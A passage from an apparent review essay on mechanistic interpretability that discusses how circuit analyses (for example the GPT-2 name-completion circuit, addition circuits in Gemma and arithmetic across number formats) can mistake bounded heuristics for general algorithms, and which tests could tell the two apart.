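Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations in this example. The paper considers redundancy a deeper problem. If several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, interventions can support several incompatible accounts of it. The paper recommends running the same analysis on comparison networks, such as one with random weights or one from partway through training.

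Comparison with a randomly weighted network is too weak a test of whether a network has learned a general procedure, because a network that had learned a depth-two table would also look very different from the random one. Comparison with a network known to rely on such a table would be more useful. If the same analysis found a head that "reads the top of the stack" in that network too, finding one in the original network would not be evidence against a table. Researchers can train these comparison networks on small tasks.

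### A circuit that worked where its algorithm should fail

One of the best-known circuits completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and others found it in the smallest GPT-2 model and described it as a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" to the prompt before John gives the drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm would discard both. They also tried prompts that mention Mary three times. The table gives the average preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in log probability.

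| Mentions of the correct name | Whole network | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit kept working and even did better than the network it was supposed to explain, but this was a side effect of the test. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on all other connections with averages. In this circuit, only John's second mention connects to the heads that detect repeated names, so those heads couldn't detect that Mary also appeared twice, and later heads suppressed only John.

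Nainani and colleagues then looked for new circuits on the longer prompts. The network used the same 26 heads, plus ten connections from Mary's second mention and ten from her third. These connections led it to suppress Mary as well, which explains why its preference for the right answer weakened. One head seemed to favour whichever name came first, and the network did better when Mary came first.

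So the circuit's parts carried over to new prompts, but the algorithm didn't. Its three steps don't depend on the order of the names, which mattered once both names were repeated. If the researchers hadn't compared the circuit with the whole network, its success on the new prompts would have looked like strong evidence for a general procedure.

A circuit can also fail to reproduce the errors a network makes on ordinary prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested four circuits for this task, one found by hand and three by automated methods. When they replaced activity outside each circuit with averages, the circuits agreed with the network on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, a circuit that disagreed with one of the network's errors gave the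 correct answer.

The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. In a follow-up on new prompts, restoring selected heads at certain positions in the sentence raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, with very little loss of agreement on correct answers. Some circuits for other tasks reproduced errors much better.

A circuit that corrects the network's mistakes can make a bounded heuristic look general, because errors often reveal where a heuristic stops working. Showing that the circuit represents the network's competence, and that the omitted parts only interfere with it, would require separate evidence, such as the interventions of Rai and colleagues on whole bracket models.

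### Whether the same circuit handles different inputs

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes checking whether a model uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. A model with a separate method for each input length must fail on long enough inputs, because it can store only finitely many methods.

Sun tested Gemma-2-2b, a model with two billion weights, on addition. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. For each combination, Sun ranked every connection in the model by how much it mattered, then compared the rankings. The combinations fell into about five groups, including numbers of equal length, a longer first number, and a longer second number. In some cases, swapping a longer and a shorter number changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the model used one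 reliable method for both orders.

The number of groups depends on how similar two circuits have to be to be grouped together. A looser threshold produced one group, and a strict enough threshold produced 64. Sun also acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same algorithm.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence that this happens. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models, where a sequence like A B C D, followed by other words and then A B C, should continue with D. They used words of different frequencies and repeated the search for a circuit several times, which gave 75 circuits.

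The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but those connections also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to have arisen mostly because the search picked among interchangeable connections.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to use a memorised list when given another. The tests correctly showed that these two rules relied on different mechanisms. The negative result for word frequency is therefore informative, though the tests could have missed very small differences or differences inside a single component.

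When running a circuit on its own, some researchers keep every outgoing connection from its parts, even those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

Different circuits are therefore weak evidence of different methods, and a stable circuit is weak evidence of a general method. The two-slot bracket rule uses the same head at depths one and two, so its circuit could look stable until someone tested depth three. Conversely, a general method for addition might use more connections for longer numbers because it has more digits to combine. Circuit stability can help researchers choose inputs to study more closely, but it doesn't show whether a method has a limit.

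de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, compared sums written in digits with the same sums written in words. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish and 6.8% with Italian. The researchers treated the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for each format as its circuit. The English circuit had the most units in common with the digit circuit, and models with more overlap between the two tended to do better in English.

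They could also predict success on individual problems. A model that made little use of its digit circuit nearly always got sums written in words wrong, while one that used it heavily was more likely to be right but still often failed. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

De Varda and colleagues say they can't infer which computation the shared units carry out. The test changes the format of the numbers without making them larger, so a model using a table for sums of up to three digits could pass if it converted words into the same internal code as digits.

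### Comparing methods without naming them

Extending a finding from one network to others requires deciding what counts as the same mechanism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* suggests comparing what the parts do, where they are, when they emerge in training, how they connect, and what pattern they form in the weights or activity. Mechanisms can match on some of these criteria and differ on others. For example, across several Pythia models that differed in size or random seed, heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but in varying positions.

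*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* compares the methods of two networks without describing either method. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, the researchers make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. The resulting score is close to 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more.

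They calibrated the score on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. On the task with John and Mary, the average score was 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but 0.13 between the two families. Earlier work also found different circuits in the two families.

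The score could be useful if researchers had a reference network with a proven general procedure and wanted to check whether another network worked the same way. But it still relies on a sample, which was 200 sentences for the task with John and Mary. On shallow brackets, a stack and a two-slot rule could produce the same activity and get a high score. The variants also depend on the circuit, so researchers might change a part that matters only for deep strings because it looks irrelevant.

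### Scoring a network with internal rules

If a task has a known method, researchers can instead list conditions that a network using that method must meet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) does this for turning English requests into database queries. A request might ask for the "url" when the database calls that column "website", so a model should look up the right name in a description of the database. The researchers trained one model with these descriptions and an otherwise identical one without them. The model trained with descriptions got 99.1% of table and column names right on new requests. The one trained without them still got 93.5% right, so it must have learned which names usually went with which words.

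The researchers then tested both models on 100 pairs of prompts. A model passed on a pair if it met three conditions:

- Changing a column name in the description changed the model's preferred answer by a set amount.
- Restoring the original activity for that name in a single layer undid at least 90% of the change.
- The layer that worked most often across all pairs also worked for this one.

The model trained with descriptions passed on 76% of the pairs, and the memorising model passed on 59%. Habibi and colleagues emphasise that this 17-point gap is larger than the gap in name accuracy. But the memorising model had learned to work without descriptions and still passed more than half the time, so a pass on a single prompt is poor evidence that a model uses the intended method.

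Ordinary tests separated the two models at least as well. The model trained with descriptions got 94% of queries completely correct, and the other got 72.1%. Removing the description at test time revealed even more, because the first model's score fell to zero while the other model had never needed descriptions.

The three conditions test whether the description affects the answer and roughly where in the network this happens, but not what the network does with the information or how far its method extends. Conditions for bracket matching could be more specific, requiring the same update to the stored record at different depths. This would still be a test on a sample, but it would check the operation that a general claim depends on.

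### Stating how far a claim extends

A more modest remedy is to claim only what an experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say what quantity they measured, which interventions they used and which explanations their evidence can't distinguish. They separate claims about correlation, about what an intervention changes, and about what would have happened on a particular input under a different intervention. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't automatically support a stronger one.

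A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the methods had shown. For instance, a paper might call a circuit "the" mechanism for a behaviour after showing only that changing the circuit alters the output. The researchers judged the strength of many claims from verbs such as "encodes", which people use loosely, so the result is better evidence about the papers' wording than about what their authors believed.

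In the bracket circuit, on strings with at most two open brackets, copying slot 2 from another string changes the predicted closing bracket to match. This result fits both a stack and a rule with two fixed slots, so it doesn't establish that the network has learned a stack. The next experiment should use a third open bracket to distinguish between them.

Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, one magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Stating the range of a claim doesn't make the finding general, but it lets other researchers see which tests could still separate the remaining explanations.

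### Several mechanisms in one network

All these proposals are hardest to apply when a network solves the same problem in more than one way. Beckmann and Queloz see language models as mixtures of good and bad mechanisms, and argue that researchers should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task instead of ranking a whole model.

There is good evidence that such mechanisms can overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe earlier work in which other attention heads took over after researchers disabled important ones. They also describe a study of Llama 2 that found several pathways producing the same answer in parallel. The question of whether a network has learned an algorithm or a heuristic may therefore have no single answer.

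Researchers can still ask whether a given mechanism is general, and on which inputs it determines the answer. Suppose a network has both a table that covers strings up to depth two and a stack that also works at greater depths. On shallow strings, disabling either one may change nothing because the other still gives the right answer. A researcher who disables parts one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Disabling both would show that the network needs at least one of them.

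At depth five, the table might push the network towards a wrong answer, and the outcome would depend on whether the table or the stack had more influence. The stack would still be a general procedure even if the network's answers didn't follow it. A researcher could confirm this by disabling the table and checking whether accuracy improved on deep strings. The criterion in *Exactness at Inference* allows for such cases because it concerns the representation a system uses on a given input, which may differ between inputs.

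This approach requires researchers to separate the mechanisms, which isn't always possible. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied look like separate heuristics when examined individually, but together they compute a remainder. Whether they count as one mechanism or many depends on how a researcher divides the network. A claim about "the mechanism" therefore has to specify which parts belong to it. The case for grouping those parts is stronger if disabling them together has an effect that their separate behaviour wouldn't predict.
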